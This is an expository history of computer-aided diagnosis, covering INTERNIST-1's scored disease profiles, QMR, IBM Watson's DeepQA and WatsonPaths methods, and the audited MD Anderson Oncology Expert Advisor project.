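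### A disease profile in INTERNIST-1

INTERNIST-1 was meant to cover all of internal medicine. By 1982 it held more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 possible findings. Each profile listed the findings that occur with a disease and gave each finding two numbers. The *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should suspect the disease. The *frequency*, from 1 to 5, measured how often people with the disease have the finding. Every finding also had an *import*, from 1 to 5, which measured how important it was to explain that finding in any patient.

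Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, printed the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, which is liver inflammation caused by drinking. The table below shows how an invented patient scores against this profile. The patient has four of the listed findings, lacks a common one and has one symptom the profile does not explain.

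| Finding | Stored value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Mallory bodies (protein clumps) in a liver sample | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| Fever, absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Symptom of medium importance, not in the profile | Import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | +19 |

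INTERNIST-1 compared diseases with one another, so a total of 19 can't be interpreted by itself. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. The program accepted a disease only when it led its nearest competitor by 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Until then it kept asking questions, either to confirm the leading disease if one was clearly ahead or to rule some out if many were close.

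Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an invited expert works through a hard case in public before the pathologist gives the answer. They looked at 42 cases from 1969 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. The program got 25 of the 43 diagnoses right, the hospital's doctors 28 and the invited experts 35. Coming close to the hospital's doctors was impressive, because journal editors had picked the cases for their difficulty. But the test left out more than half of the original cases because the knowledge base lacked some of their diseases, and nobody could have removed such cases in everyday use. The researchers judged the program too unreliable for use with patients.

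### Causes, time and several diseases at once

A profile is much like an illness script, but INTERNIST-1 kept the enabling conditions and the consequences in one list and left out the fault that connects them. This caused its most common type of error in the test. In one case the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain in liver disease, and counted the patient's low potassium as explained because it was in the profile. Low potassium helps bring on that condition but does not result from it, so a doctor would have gone on to ask why the potassium was low.

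The missing connections also distorted the scores. Someone with too much of the pigment bilirubin in the blood usually has it in the urine too, but the program counted the two findings as separate evidence, which favored whichever disease most often explains such findings. In one case, the program could not determine whether the mass pressing on the stomach of a patient with pancreatitis came from the pancreas or the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer.

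INTERNIST-1 could diagnose several diseases in one patient, which some rival programs could not, but only one at a time. Once it had accepted a disease, it set aside every finding listed in that disease's profile and started on the rest. It could not withdraw a diagnosis that later evidence contradicted, or assess the whole case to determine how one disease was changing the appearance of another.

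INTERNIST-1 also had no way to represent how symptoms developed over time. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) gives the example of appendicitis, where pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right within hours and is followed by fever. A person with Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the bowel, may have had the lower-right pain and fever for a long time before any pain near the navel. The order of symptoms distinguishes the two diseases, but users entered almost the same list of symptoms for both, with only "acute" or "chronic" to tell them apart.

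Harry Pople, the project's computer scientist, set out to add causes, timing and severity in a successor called CADUCEUS. It needed much richer profiles, but few published case series described how an illness developed over time, and those that did had no common way of doing it. Myers remarked that the existing knowledge base had taken ten years of work and that the new one would take another "person-century". He and Miller kept the old profiles and left Pople to continue with CADUCEUS.

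### Getting the knowledge in

Getting expertise into a program and keeping it current was slow work, a problem that builders of expert systems called the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Adding one disease to INTERNIST-1 took two to four weeks of full-time effort. For each disease, a contributor read textbooks and 50 to 250 articles, listed an average of 85 findings and took the draft to a seminar led by Myers. The project eventually took about 50 person-years.

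*Tacit knowledge*, which experts have but cannot put into words, is the usual explanation for the bottleneck and is surely part of it. But INTERNIST-1 relied on interviews less than its reputation suggests. Pople began by recording Myers thinking aloud about hard cases, and built a program that reasoned from the mechanisms of disease. The team dropped that program after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. Although Myers had a photographic memory, he then decided to include a finding in a disease profile only if two separate groups had reported it in print.

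Contributors could work out frequencies from published reports by counting how many patients with a disease had the finding. But evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians, because medical articles rarely report how strongly a symptom should suggest one disease over another. This judgement is close to what distinguishes an experienced doctor from a well-read student. The values did not depend entirely on individual judgement, though. Once half the profiles existed, the team could often infer a new value from those already given to other diseases with the same symptom. And when clinicians at seven sites each wrote a profile of kidney abscess from the same 109 articles, the results were very similar.

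Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1% to 3% a year, whereas knowledge of the best treatments has a half-life of a few years. A knowledge base of recommended treatments is therefore much more work to maintain than one of symptoms, and IBM later chose cancer treatment for the product that relied on doctors' entries.

Software that could read articles would have removed much of this labor, and IBM tried to build it. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that found most of its links between symptoms and diseases by querying Watson's texts. But such software could not supply what the articles left out, and the Pittsburgh team had found them weak on how illnesses progress and how much suspicion a finding should raise.

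### Do experts follow rules?

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, both at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the bottleneck had a deeper cause. In their view, people follow rules mainly while they are learning. Beginners get rules about features that anyone can recognize, as when a student driver learns to change gear at a certain speed. With experience, they stop relying on the rules. Experts see a situation as similar to ones they have met before, and the right response comes to mind at the same time.

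If this is correct, asking experts for their rules will not produce their expertise. They will repeat what they learned as beginners, or make up a rule that fits the case. The Dreyfuses expected programs built from such rules to be competent, and often useful, but not expert. As evidence, they had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud at about one a second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the adding left him little attention for working out his moves.

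Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford group behind MYCIN, held that experts do use rules, many of them private rules of thumb that no textbook contains and that experts no longer notice using. A patient interviewer can bring these out by going through one case after another. The chess experiment does not refute this, because a distracted player might still apply rules without noticing them.

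Builders could also point to MYCIN, whose prescriptions specialists rated as highly as those of Stanford's faculty. This showed that a program made of rules can give expert advice on some problems, however experts themselves reason. It is weaker evidence for rules in general, because MYCIN covered a narrow subject and received its cases already summarized. INTERNIST-1 used scored profiles on a broader range of cases and performed well below the invited experts, much as the Dreyfuses would have predicted.

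Schwartz and colleagues partly agreed with the brothers. They wrote that rules "capture only the surface behavior of experts", but thought the missing part was knowledge of how diseases work, which a programmer could in principle write down. The experiments on remembered patients suggest that writing this down would still leave something out, since a case that doctors had seen weeks earlier could change their diagnosis. But most of INTERNIST-1's recorded errors were of the kind Schwartz and colleagues described. It confused causes with effects and lost track of the order of events, both of which can be explained in a textbook.

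The Leeds program fits neither account well. It used only counts from past cases, with no rules from experts and no understanding of disease, yet it outperformed experienced surgeons at the hospital where it was developed. The Dreyfuses' argument is about knowledge that experts have to state. A program that learns from enough cases doesn't need them to do so, though the Leeds program also learned the peculiarities of one hospital.

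### What doctors went on using

An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, most of it spent translating the case into the program's vocabulary and waiting. Miller and Myers came to think the program was solving the wrong problem, since few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case. In the 1980s they put the same profiles on personal computers as Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which answered smaller questions in seconds to a few minutes. A doctor could ask which diseases resemble gout, or what to check next if lupus seemed likely. Matching findings to profiles was enough for a case like one with a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell level, for which QMR listed 135 possibilities with a form of bacterial endocarditis at the top.

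Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested QMR and three competitors, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that a group of experts considered reasonable, and most of their suggestions were irrelevant. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and found relevant on reflection. Kassirer (1994), in *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave the programs a C.

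With results like these, a doctor had to be good enough to recognize the useful suggestions and ignore the others. QMR went on sale in the early 1990s and was off the market by 2010. Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers never got enough training. At demonstrations, he had seen that even able clinicians could not use it well after an hour's lecture. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in the 1980s, lasted longer. Hospitals and medical schools were still using it decades later, mostly to remind doctors of diseases they might have overlooked.

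## How Watson answered medical questions

Watson worked from the original text of encyclopedias, newspapers and books, whereas INTERNIST-1 could use only what its contributors had entered in its disease profiles, one finding at a time. IBM's researchers developed Watson's question-answering design, DeepQA, on quiz-show clues, and the way it handled those clues explains many of its later successes and failures in medicine.

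### From a clue to an answer

In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe first trying to adapt an older IBM system that four people had worked on for six years. It got 13% of the *Jeopardy!* clues right. They also tried two simpler programs. One searched text and offered the titles of the documents it found as answers. The other looked up the names in a clue in a database. Text search did better overall, but its scores gave little indication of which answers to trust. The database program's confidence scores were more reliable, but it could handle only a limited number of clues. To win, Watson needed both wide coverage and reliable confidence scores.

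DeepQA began with *question analysis*, in which it looked for the word that indicates the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a chess clue whose answer is castling. A sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different such words, and about 12% of the clues had none, so the team could not just list the answer types and prepare for each. DeepQA also split compound clues into parts and looked for relations, such as one state bordering another.

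When DeepQA recognized a relation that a database covered, it could look up the answer directly. This worked for fewer than 2% of clues, so Watson relied mainly on text. The relations were so varied that even software that reliably recognized the most common ones would have helped with only about a quarter of the clues.

The next step was *search*. Several search engines looked for documents and passages related to the clue, and the program extracted names, titles and phrases from them as *candidate answers*, usually several hundred. The team tuned this step until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. Watson could not answer the other 15% correctly, because the later steps only chose among the candidates already found.

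A quick filter reduced the list to about 100. For each remaining candidate, Watson ran a second search that combined the candidate with the words of the clue, and more than 50 programs called *scorers* rated the passages it found. One clue was about the person who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and one passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally. A scorer that compares the grammar of the clue and the passage rates Nixon higher, because he received the pardon. Other scorers checked facts about time and place. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date check removed Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

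Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each answer's scores into a single *confidence*, an estimate of the chance that the answer was right. It had learned from about 25,000 old clues with known answers how much weight to give each score. The whole process took two hours per clue on a single processor, but three to five seconds when spread over 2,500 processor cores. By 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time on the 70% of clues it was most confident about.

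Watson learned from the old clues how much weight to give each kind of evidence, for instance that matching grammar is a better sign than matching words. It still had to find any facts about Nixon in its documents, because the training didn't supply them. Training therefore improved how Watson read, which is a much narrower kind of learning than a doctor gets from a series of patients.

### Moving Watson to medicine

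IBM had some early evidence that Watson's design would work on other material, though a good part of its accuracy depended on adapting it to the new questions. In 2010 the team tried Watson on a standard set of research questions, which were simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues. It answered 51% correctly before they adapted it and 67% afterwards, nearly as many as on *Jeopardy!*.

In *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues described the first steps towards doing the same for medicine. The new content was fairly easy to obtain and included the Merck Manual, a widely used reference book, and several works from the American College of Physicians, the professional body for specialists in internal medicine.

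The team could rework some of Watson's old components for medicine. *Clinical Decision Support*, a set of IBM slides (Kohn, 2012), suggested that programs written for geography could be applied to the human body, to follow a pain that moves from the fingertips up the left arm. Watson also needed new components, such as one that matched patients' everyday words to medical terms. In one of Kohn's examples, someone asks what condition causes a red, painful eye with blurred vision, floating spots and sensitivity to light. Watson answers uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye, with 91% confidence, followed by iritis at 48% and keratitis at 29%. These figures add up to 168%, so they are separate estimates for each answer and can't be read as the odds of one disease against another.

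Adapting Watson to a new subject required questions with known answers, and these were the hardest thing to obtain. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes the process. Engineers train the system on one set of questions and test it on another. Experts in the subject then review the results, because Watson may give a correct answer that is missing from the answer key. Researchers sort the remaining errors by cause, such as a search that never found the answer or a scorer that undervalued it. Before fixing anything, they estimate how many more questions Watson could answer correctly as a result, to avoid "mole whacking", Ferrucci and Brown's term for fixing one narrow problem after another. They keep the changes that help and repeat the process. Ferrucci and Brown called sufficient data "absolutely key" and thought that general methods would be very hard or even impossible to develop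 without it.

Watson needed so many questions partly because most of its candidate answers were wrong, which left few examples for learning what right answers have in common. In training, each candidate counts as one example, labeled right or wrong. On *Jeopardy!* there was about one right answer for every 100 wrong ones, according to *DeepQA Jeopardy! Gamification*, but when IBM moved Watson to fields such as medicine and finance, the ratio started at one in 100,000.

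IEEE Spectrum described Watson's medical training as arduous. Doctors and computer scientists entered case studies and asked thousands of questions, and researchers adjusted the algorithms by hand when the answers were poor. Watson had removed the need to write disease profiles, but knowledge acquisition was still a bottleneck because experts now had to supply questions and check answers.

### The Doctor's Dilemma quiz

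The team took questions from Doctor's Dilemma, the American College of Physicians' quiz competition for doctors in training. A typical question is close to a *Jeopardy!* clue on a medical subject. One asks which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which growths form in the bowel. The answer is the APC gene.

IBM used 5,000 of these questions to train Watson and 188 others to test it. The main measure was how often the right answer appeared anywhere in Watson's top ten. This rose from 49% of the test questions (about 92) before the adaptation to 77% (about 145) afterwards. The 77% is not comparable with Watson's 85% on *Jeopardy!*, where only the first answer counted, because it is much easier to include the right answer among ten than to rank it first.

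William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics at Oregon Health & Science University, was glad to see a proper evaluation of Watson after two years of press releases, but in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine* (2013) he found several faults with it. The team had not compared Watson with any other search system. When Hersh typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the answer appeared in the first result each time. The paper did not print the 188 test questions, so readers could not judge how hard they were, and nobody had tested whether Watson told doctors anything new or changed a decision. Three questions are far too few to show that Google would have matched Watson, but they suggest that an ordinary search engine could answer at least some of the test questions.

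Many medical decisions also lack the undisputed answers that quiz questions have. An answer key for the penicillin case on which MYCIN's judges disagreed would have had to include one side's answer, and Watson would have learned that answer as correct.

### Splitting a case into smaller questions

A patient's case is also longer than a quiz question, and often no single document contains the answer. Kohn's slides describe a 58-year-old woman with fever, dizziness, a dry mouth, thirst, frequent urination and trouble swallowing. As the slides add more of her record, the leading diagnosis changes from influenza to a urinary tract infection and later to diabetes. A urinary infection can explain thirst indirectly, because it causes fever and fever can make a person thirsty. A program that only compares the whole case with passages of text will miss this link unless one passage contains both steps.

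IBM designed WatsonPaths to try to answer medical questions by connecting separate facts. Lally and colleagues began by asking people with medical training how they would answer exam questions about patients. Many drew a diagram that led from the symptoms through their likely causes to a conclusion. One question described a 32-year-old woman with diabetes, failing kidneys, low hemoglobin, and normal-looking red blood cells. The kidneys produce erythropoietin, a hormone the body needs to make red blood cells. A lack of it causes anemia with normal-looking cells. These facts are in textbooks, and combining them with the patient's findings gives the answer, erythropoietin deficiency.

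In an earlier version of the paper, from 2014, Lally and colleagues wrote that medical students' explanations of their reasoning had inspired the design of WatsonPaths. If so, IBM took its model of medical reasoning partly from people without much clinical experience, who still work through a case link by link. Experienced doctors mostly no longer need to do this. The design could still work, since a program doesn't have to reach a diagnosis the way an internist does.

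Another exam question shows the steps. A 63-year-old has had a tremor at rest for two years. It began in the left hand and now affects the whole arm. The patient also shows little facial expression and has difficulty walking. The question is which part of the nervous system is most likely affected. The patient has Parkinson's disease, which damages a small region deep in the brain called the substantia nigra.

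WatsonPaths first extracted the findings from the text, and all its later reasoning started from them. It analyzed the grammar of each sentence and looked up the terms in a medical dictionary. Hand-written rules recognized denials, such as "no cough", and translated laboratory values, so that a hemoglobin of 9 grams per deciliter became "low hemoglobin". Errors in these components compounded one another, so the team added a statistical model trained on cases that medical students had marked up. On unseen cases, 71% of what the combined system extracted was correct (its *precision*), and it found 65% of what was there (its *recall*). In a case with 20 items to extract, it would typically find 13 and add about five wrong ones.

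The program then chose the most promising items and turned them into questions for Watson. It decided what to ask using a small chart of how medical concepts relate, which the team called the Emerald because of its shape. The chart links findings to diseases, so for this patient the program asked which disease causes a resting tremor, an expressionless face and difficulty in walking. Watson's answers included Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and diseases of the cerebellum.

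WatsonPaths also worked backwards from the answer options. For the substantia nigra, it queried Watson for the disease most likely to affect that region, and the answers included "Parkinson disease". Another component identified this as the same illness as "Parkinson's disease", which connected the symptoms to the right option. The results formed a graph, with a node for each statement about the patient and a link wherever one statement supported another. The full graph for this question had 333 nodes and 444 links.

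### How it combined the evidence

Each link had a strength between 0 and 1, which came mainly from Watson's confidence in its answer. WatsonPaths combined links that led to the same node using a formula called *noisy-OR*. It treats each finding as an independent reason that might be enough to establish the conclusion, and calculates the chance that at least one of them is.

Suppose that resting tremor supports Parkinson's disease with strength 0.8 and difficulty in walking supports it with strength 0.4. The chance that the tremor fails to establish the disease is 0.2, and the chance that the walking difficulty fails to is 0.6. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the probability of the disease is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Confidence weakens as it passes along a chain. A further link of strength 0.9 passes 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.792 to the next node. In Lally and colleagues' example, that link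 only connects "Parkinson disease" with "Parkinson's disease", so a difference in spelling lowers the probability by 0.088. Evidence against a disease reduces the total in a similar way, and a contrary finding of strength 0.5 would halve 0.88 to 0.44.

This is the same arithmetic that MYCIN used in the 1970s to combine two rules in favor of a conclusion. MYCIN's strengths came from specialists, though, while WatsonPaths obtained most of its own from text. (In real graphs, where links can run in circles, the program estimated the probabilities by repeated random sampling, but the idea was the same.)

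The formula is correct only if the findings are independent. Suppose a case mentions a resting tremor in one sentence and a hand that shakes when not in use in another, and the program treats them as two findings of strength 0.8 each. It then calculates 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96, but the patient has only one symptom, so the figure should still be 0.8. Lally and colleagues addressed this problem in one version of their model. If the program had merged two nodes because they meant the same thing, it used only the stronger of their links. That gives 0.8 in this example, provided the program detects that the two descriptions match.

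Merging does not help when two different findings have a common cause. Like INTERNIST-1, noisy-OR would count bilirubin twice if it was found in both the blood and the urine. WatsonPaths may have made double counting more likely because it generated questions about whole sentences, single findings and combinations of findings. The same symptom could therefore enter the graph by several routes. The team used this approach because more questions gave the program more chances to find a useful chain.

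Watson also had trouble with the direction of links between diseases and symptoms. Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks, causes fever, and Watson could find plenty of text to support that. But fever is weak evidence for Lyme disease because so many other things cause it. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 patients, 50 have Lyme disease, and 35 of those 50 (70%) have a fever. If another 4,965 patients have a fever for some other reason, then only 35 of the 5,000 patients with a fever have Lyme disease, or 0.7%.

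INTERNIST-1 had kept these two quantities separate, as frequency and evoking strength. WatsonPaths used one number, which measured how well the text supported the answer to a question and was strictly neither frequency nor evoking strength. If Watson answered "Parkinson's disease" with 73% confidence when asked what causes a resting tremor, WatsonPaths gave the link from tremor to Parkinson's a strength of 0.73. The Pittsburgh team had rarely found evoking strengths in articles, and a program that reads the same kind of articles will have trouble finding them too.

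IBM's team tried to correct this with a version in which diseases explain findings, so that a common symptom with many possible causes would count for less. This did not measurably improve the results, and Lally and colleagues suspected that errors elsewhere in the system were hiding the benefit. They may have been right, but exam questions usually give several specific clues to the answer, so a program can often answer correctly even if it gives too much weight to a common symptom such as fever.

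### The test on exam questions

For the main test, the team used 2,190 multiple-choice questions from two publishers of study material for medical exams. Each question described a patient in about a paragraph and offered 5.2 possible answers on average. The team left out questions that depended on images. They used 1,000 questions for training and 690 for development, and kept the remaining 500 to test the system on questions it had not seen.

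IBM researchers compared WatsonPaths with two other methods. The simpler one searched medical texts for each sentence of the question, collected 100 passages and chose the option those passages mentioned most often. The other was the medical version of Watson, which treated the whole case as one long question. Guessing would have been right about 19.8% of the time.

| Method | All 500 questions | 156 questions asking for a diagnosis | The other 344 questions |
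|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 30.6% | 41.0% | 26% |
| Watson | 42.0% | 53.8% | 37% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% | 41% |

WatsonPaths answered 240 questions correctly, compared with 210 for Watson and 153 for text search. Its improvement over Watson is too large to attribute to chance. It also scored higher than Watson, 67.5% against 59.8%, on a measure that rewards higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones, although the difference on the diagnosis questions alone could have been due to chance.

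Lally and colleagues report that WatsonPaths gained on questions where a second finding ruled out the obvious diagnosis or remained unexplained by it, and that irrelevant details affected it less. Watson did well when one phrase in a short question was strongly associated with the right disease. But it treated every part of a question as potentially relevant, so irrelevant details could lower the score of the right answer, which is a serious weakness in a program meant for hospital records.

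Over half of the additional correct answers came from the diagnosis questions, although these made up less than a third of the test. The other questions asked about matters such as the best treatment or the organism responsible for an infection, and most of them required a diagnosis along the way. WatsonPaths answered only about two in five of these correctly. The low scores are not surprising, because a program that has to identify the disease before finding the treatment can make a mistake at either step. Still, when the team reported these scores in 2014, IBM was already selling Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. That product relied on training by specialists, so the test is weak evidence about the quality of its advice, but it shows how far IBM's researchers still were from getting such advice out of textbooks automatically.

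A lack of clinical experience probably doesn't explain the 52% of questions that WatsonPaths got wrong, because publishers write these questions for students, and much of what a student needs to answer them is in books. The system had more basic weaknesses. It missed about a third of what it should have extracted from each case, and it depended on a question-answering program that was often wrong. The team expected the biggest gains to come from improving Watson's answers to the smaller questions.

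These results are from 2014, so they are weak evidence of what a program can do with medical text today. Language models now score above 90% on similar multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam.

### What the design left out

The exam questions also didn't require WatsonPaths to do some of the work that doctors do, such as reasoning about how an illness develops. DeepQA could compare dates well enough to rule out Thoreau, and Kohn proposed in a set of slides that this ability be used for the timing of symptoms. The example was influenza, which starts with a sudden fever and aches, followed by a worsening cough, then recovery from the worst symptoms within a few days. WatsonPaths could attach a phrase like "began 2 years ago" to a tremor and include it in a question. But every statement in its graph was either true or false of the patient, and the graph did not represent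 the order of events.

Lally and colleagues wrote that adding events would require a major extension, and they doubted it was necessary for the licensing exam. They may well have been right about the exam, but a doctor's illness script includes the course of the disease, and INTERNIST-1 had already shown that leaving it out caused problems. A team that adds only what raises an exam score has little reason to fix a problem that the exam rarely tests.

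WatsonPaths also did not have to find out anything about the patient. Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues had wanted a system that would notice when information was missing and use that in a dialogue with the doctor, and Kohn's slides listed this among Watson's abilities. The version tested sent one round of questions to Watson and none to a person, then gave its answer. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, by contrast, both kept asking the user for facts they needed. As in the test of MYCIN, someone had also already examined each patient and decided what to write down.

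IBM was developing an interactive version with the Cleveland Clinic's medical school. Students could accept or correct each step, add findings of their own and judge the passages that Watson offered as evidence. The team hoped that the corrections would improve Watson and that the students would learn from using it. In 2014 the team was still preparing a pilot. They admitted that checking every step might be impractical for a record of several hundred pages.

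The test also didn't require WatsonPaths to think of the diagnosis. Each question came with about five options, so WatsonPaths searched backwards from each one and could apply a rule that exactly one had to be right. Lally and colleagues thought a step for proposing diagnoses would be easy to add. Generating some candidates would probably have been easy, since Watson's answers already contained the names of diseases, but proposing good ones is much harder. In the early studies of clinical reasoning, this ability set experts apart from novices. Because the test supplied the options, WatsonPaths' scores cannot show whether it could have proposed good diagnoses itself.

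## Why patient records did not give Watson experience

IBM tested WatsonPaths on exam questions that describe a patient in about a paragraph, but Watson's trainers also wanted it to learn from real patients. A doctor who helped train it outlined a plan resembling medical school in slides that NIST, the American standards agency, posted online. Watson would start with textbooks and quiz questions, and a computer simulation of the human body would help it with physiology. Then, like a third-year student moving to the wards, it would get "experiential learning" from electronic patient records.

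The slides use pneumonia to show what records could add. A program can use textbooks and articles to work out which types of pneumonia fit a patient's symptoms. It can also learn from the hospital's own records which types doctors there have diagnosed in the past few days, and which causes the laboratory later confirmed. It could do this for far more patients than one doctor ever sees. Larry Norton had hoped for much the same thing at Sloan Kettering.

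The plan required software that could read patient records and hospitals that would supply enough of them. To give advice about treatment, the program also had to work out which treatments had helped. All three proved difficult, and only reading the records has since become much easier.

### What is in a patient record

In 2011 the Watson team examined the record system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which had a very good reputation. It stored almost everything about a patient electronically, going back more than 15 years. But according to the slides, the team was surprised by how primitive the system was. A doctor could not search a patient's record for a word such as "rash", let alone search many patients' records at once.

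Most of the information in patient records was free text, full of misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations. Doctors routinely pasted laboratory results, scan reports and other notes into their own, so the same passages kept reappearing. Each patient also had a problem list, which was meant to be a short summary of what was wrong, but nobody was responsible for keeping it accurate. Any doctor could add a problem, and very few removed one that had gone away, so the entries often contradicted one another.

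Doctors can manage with such records because they know how their colleagues write them. If a note from March reads "now on second cycle of chemotherapy" and the same sentence appears in April, May and June, a doctor will suspect copying and check the pharmacy orders to find out when the treatment ended. A program that treats every note as accurate will conclude that the second cycle lasted four months. If it combines evidence as WatsonPaths did, and does not recognize the copies, it may also assign higher confidence to that conclusion with each one. Even a short phrase can be ambiguous. *Training and Validation of CARAai*, about a newer system for reading cancer records, points out that "stage 3" may describe a cancer or chronic kidney disease.

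At the Cleveland Clinic, the physician Neil Mehta was working on this problem with the Watson EMR Assistant, which was meant to summarize patient records for doctors. WatsonPaths also needed these summaries, because it could help with a real patient only if another program first interpreted the record. In June 2015, about 20 months after IBM unveiled the two projects, Mehta told IEEE Spectrum, "We are not there yet." The magazine attributed much of the difficulty to the records, which hospitals had originally organized for administration instead of patient care.

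Other software was already useful for querying patient records. Massachusetts General Hospital had developed QPID (Queriable Patient Inference Dossier), which doctors used in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in 2014. A doctor who queries a record can disregard a mistake in the result. Watson's assistant, however, had to produce a summary for another program to reason from, and that program would have had little chance of detecting errors in the summary.

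### The Oncology Expert Advisor

The most ambitious attempt to teach Watson from records was at MD Anderson, which signed its first contract for the project in June 2012. Lynda Chin, a cancer researcher there, led the work. At first the project covered only the lower-risk form of myelodysplastic syndrome, a blood disorder in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy cells. The team later added other leukemias and lung cancer. By October 2013, when the center publicly showed a prototype, the project was part of a program that aimed to dramatically cut deaths from eight types of cancer, as The Texas Tribune (2013) reported.

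The Oncology Expert Advisor had to summarize the patient's history from the record before it could suggest approved treatments and clinical trials. Chin's team spent many hours on the summarizing step, because every doctor wrote differently and the notes were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. "Teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought," Chin told STAT, in an investigation that Scientific American republished.

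*MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor Powered by IBM Watson* (2014) describes an early test with promising results. The team loaded 400 past cases into the system and tested it on 200 leukemia cases. Its suggestions for standard treatment were 82.6% accurate, and the rate of wrong suggestions made with high confidence was 2.9%. The team judged accuracy by what MD Anderson's doctors had decided, so a system could score well by learning the doctors' habits, whether or not the patients did well.

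A fuller account appeared in 2019, after the project had ended. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care* reports the accuracy of the reading step as *F1 scores*, which combine precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. The scores were 90% to 96% for facts that don't depend on time, such as the diagnosis, but only 63% to 65% for facts that do, such as a patient's treatment history. If precision and recall were both 64%, the program would find 16 of 25 events in a patient's treatment history, miss nine and add nine wrong ones.

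An error of that kind matters a great deal in cancer care because the next treatment depends on what the patient has already received, in what order, and whether the tumor shrank or grew in response. A program that gets wrong whether a drug was given before or after a relapse may rule the drug out as a failure when it worked, or recommend it again when it failed. INTERNIST-1 and WatsonPaths both left out the order of events. The Oncology Expert Advisor tried to recover it but was much worse at this than at finding the diagnosis.

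The system did better at the later steps. Working from patient profiles, it found 99.9% of the approved treatment options, and 88% of the options it suggested were correct. For clinical trials, both figures were about 97%. Matching a patient to approved drugs was apparently easier than working out what had happened to the patient. These scores don't measure whether the system could choose the best of several approved drugs, which is where a specialist's judgement matters most.

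The project still depended on experts when it used patient records. Someone had to establish the right answers for about 1,000 patients so that the team could train and test the system. The 2019 paper concludes that such projects need clinical expertise at every stage, from design to testing.

Some of MD Anderson's doctors thought highly of the result. In 2015 Koichi Takahashi, a leukemia specialist there, told The Washington Post that Watson's ability to put together a patient's history was "amazing" and said, "He beats me." His praise is hard to reconcile with Watson's score of about 64% for treatment timelines. Perhaps a fast summary with mistakes is still a great help to a doctor who would otherwise be up all night reading the record. Takahashi may also have been thinking of the facts the system found reliably.

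### What the auditors found

MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on the project by early 2017, when the University of Texas System, which runs the center, published its review. About $39 million went to IBM and $23 million to the consulting firm PwC, according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. The review's findings, as quoted in that article, were that no doctor was using the system to treat patients and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. IBM had stopped supporting it on September 1, 2016. The agreement then in force described it as not ready for clinical use and prohibited using it to treat patients, except for testing.

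The team ran its pilots for leukemia and lung cancer on MD Anderson's old record system, ClinicStation. The center later switched to Epic, a commercial system, but nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to work with it. The program therefore lost access to current patients' records, whereas a doctor would have needed some training on the new screens.

Most of the audit is about contracts. The University of Texas System's *Annual Audit Report* (2017) summarizes the audit as finding that MD Anderson's purchasing procedures were adequate but that staff had not consistently applied them to the project. The auditors faulted Chin for signing contracts without authority and for paying invoices when the center had not received the contracted services. Chin, who had left MD Anderson in April 2015, told Xconomy in *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* that signing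 one change order had been a mistake. But Chin called the finding on invoices inaccurate, saying the contractors had delivered their work, though not exactly as the contracts had specified 18 months earlier. Chin considered the project a research experiment and a technical success.

The auditors did not judge whether Watson could do the job, although people often cite the audit as proof that it could not. McCallion (2017) reported in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* that they wrote that nobody should take their results as an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. IBM made the same point and said that the system had achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer. If IBM measured this against the doctors' own decisions, as in the leukemia test, the figure has the same limitation.

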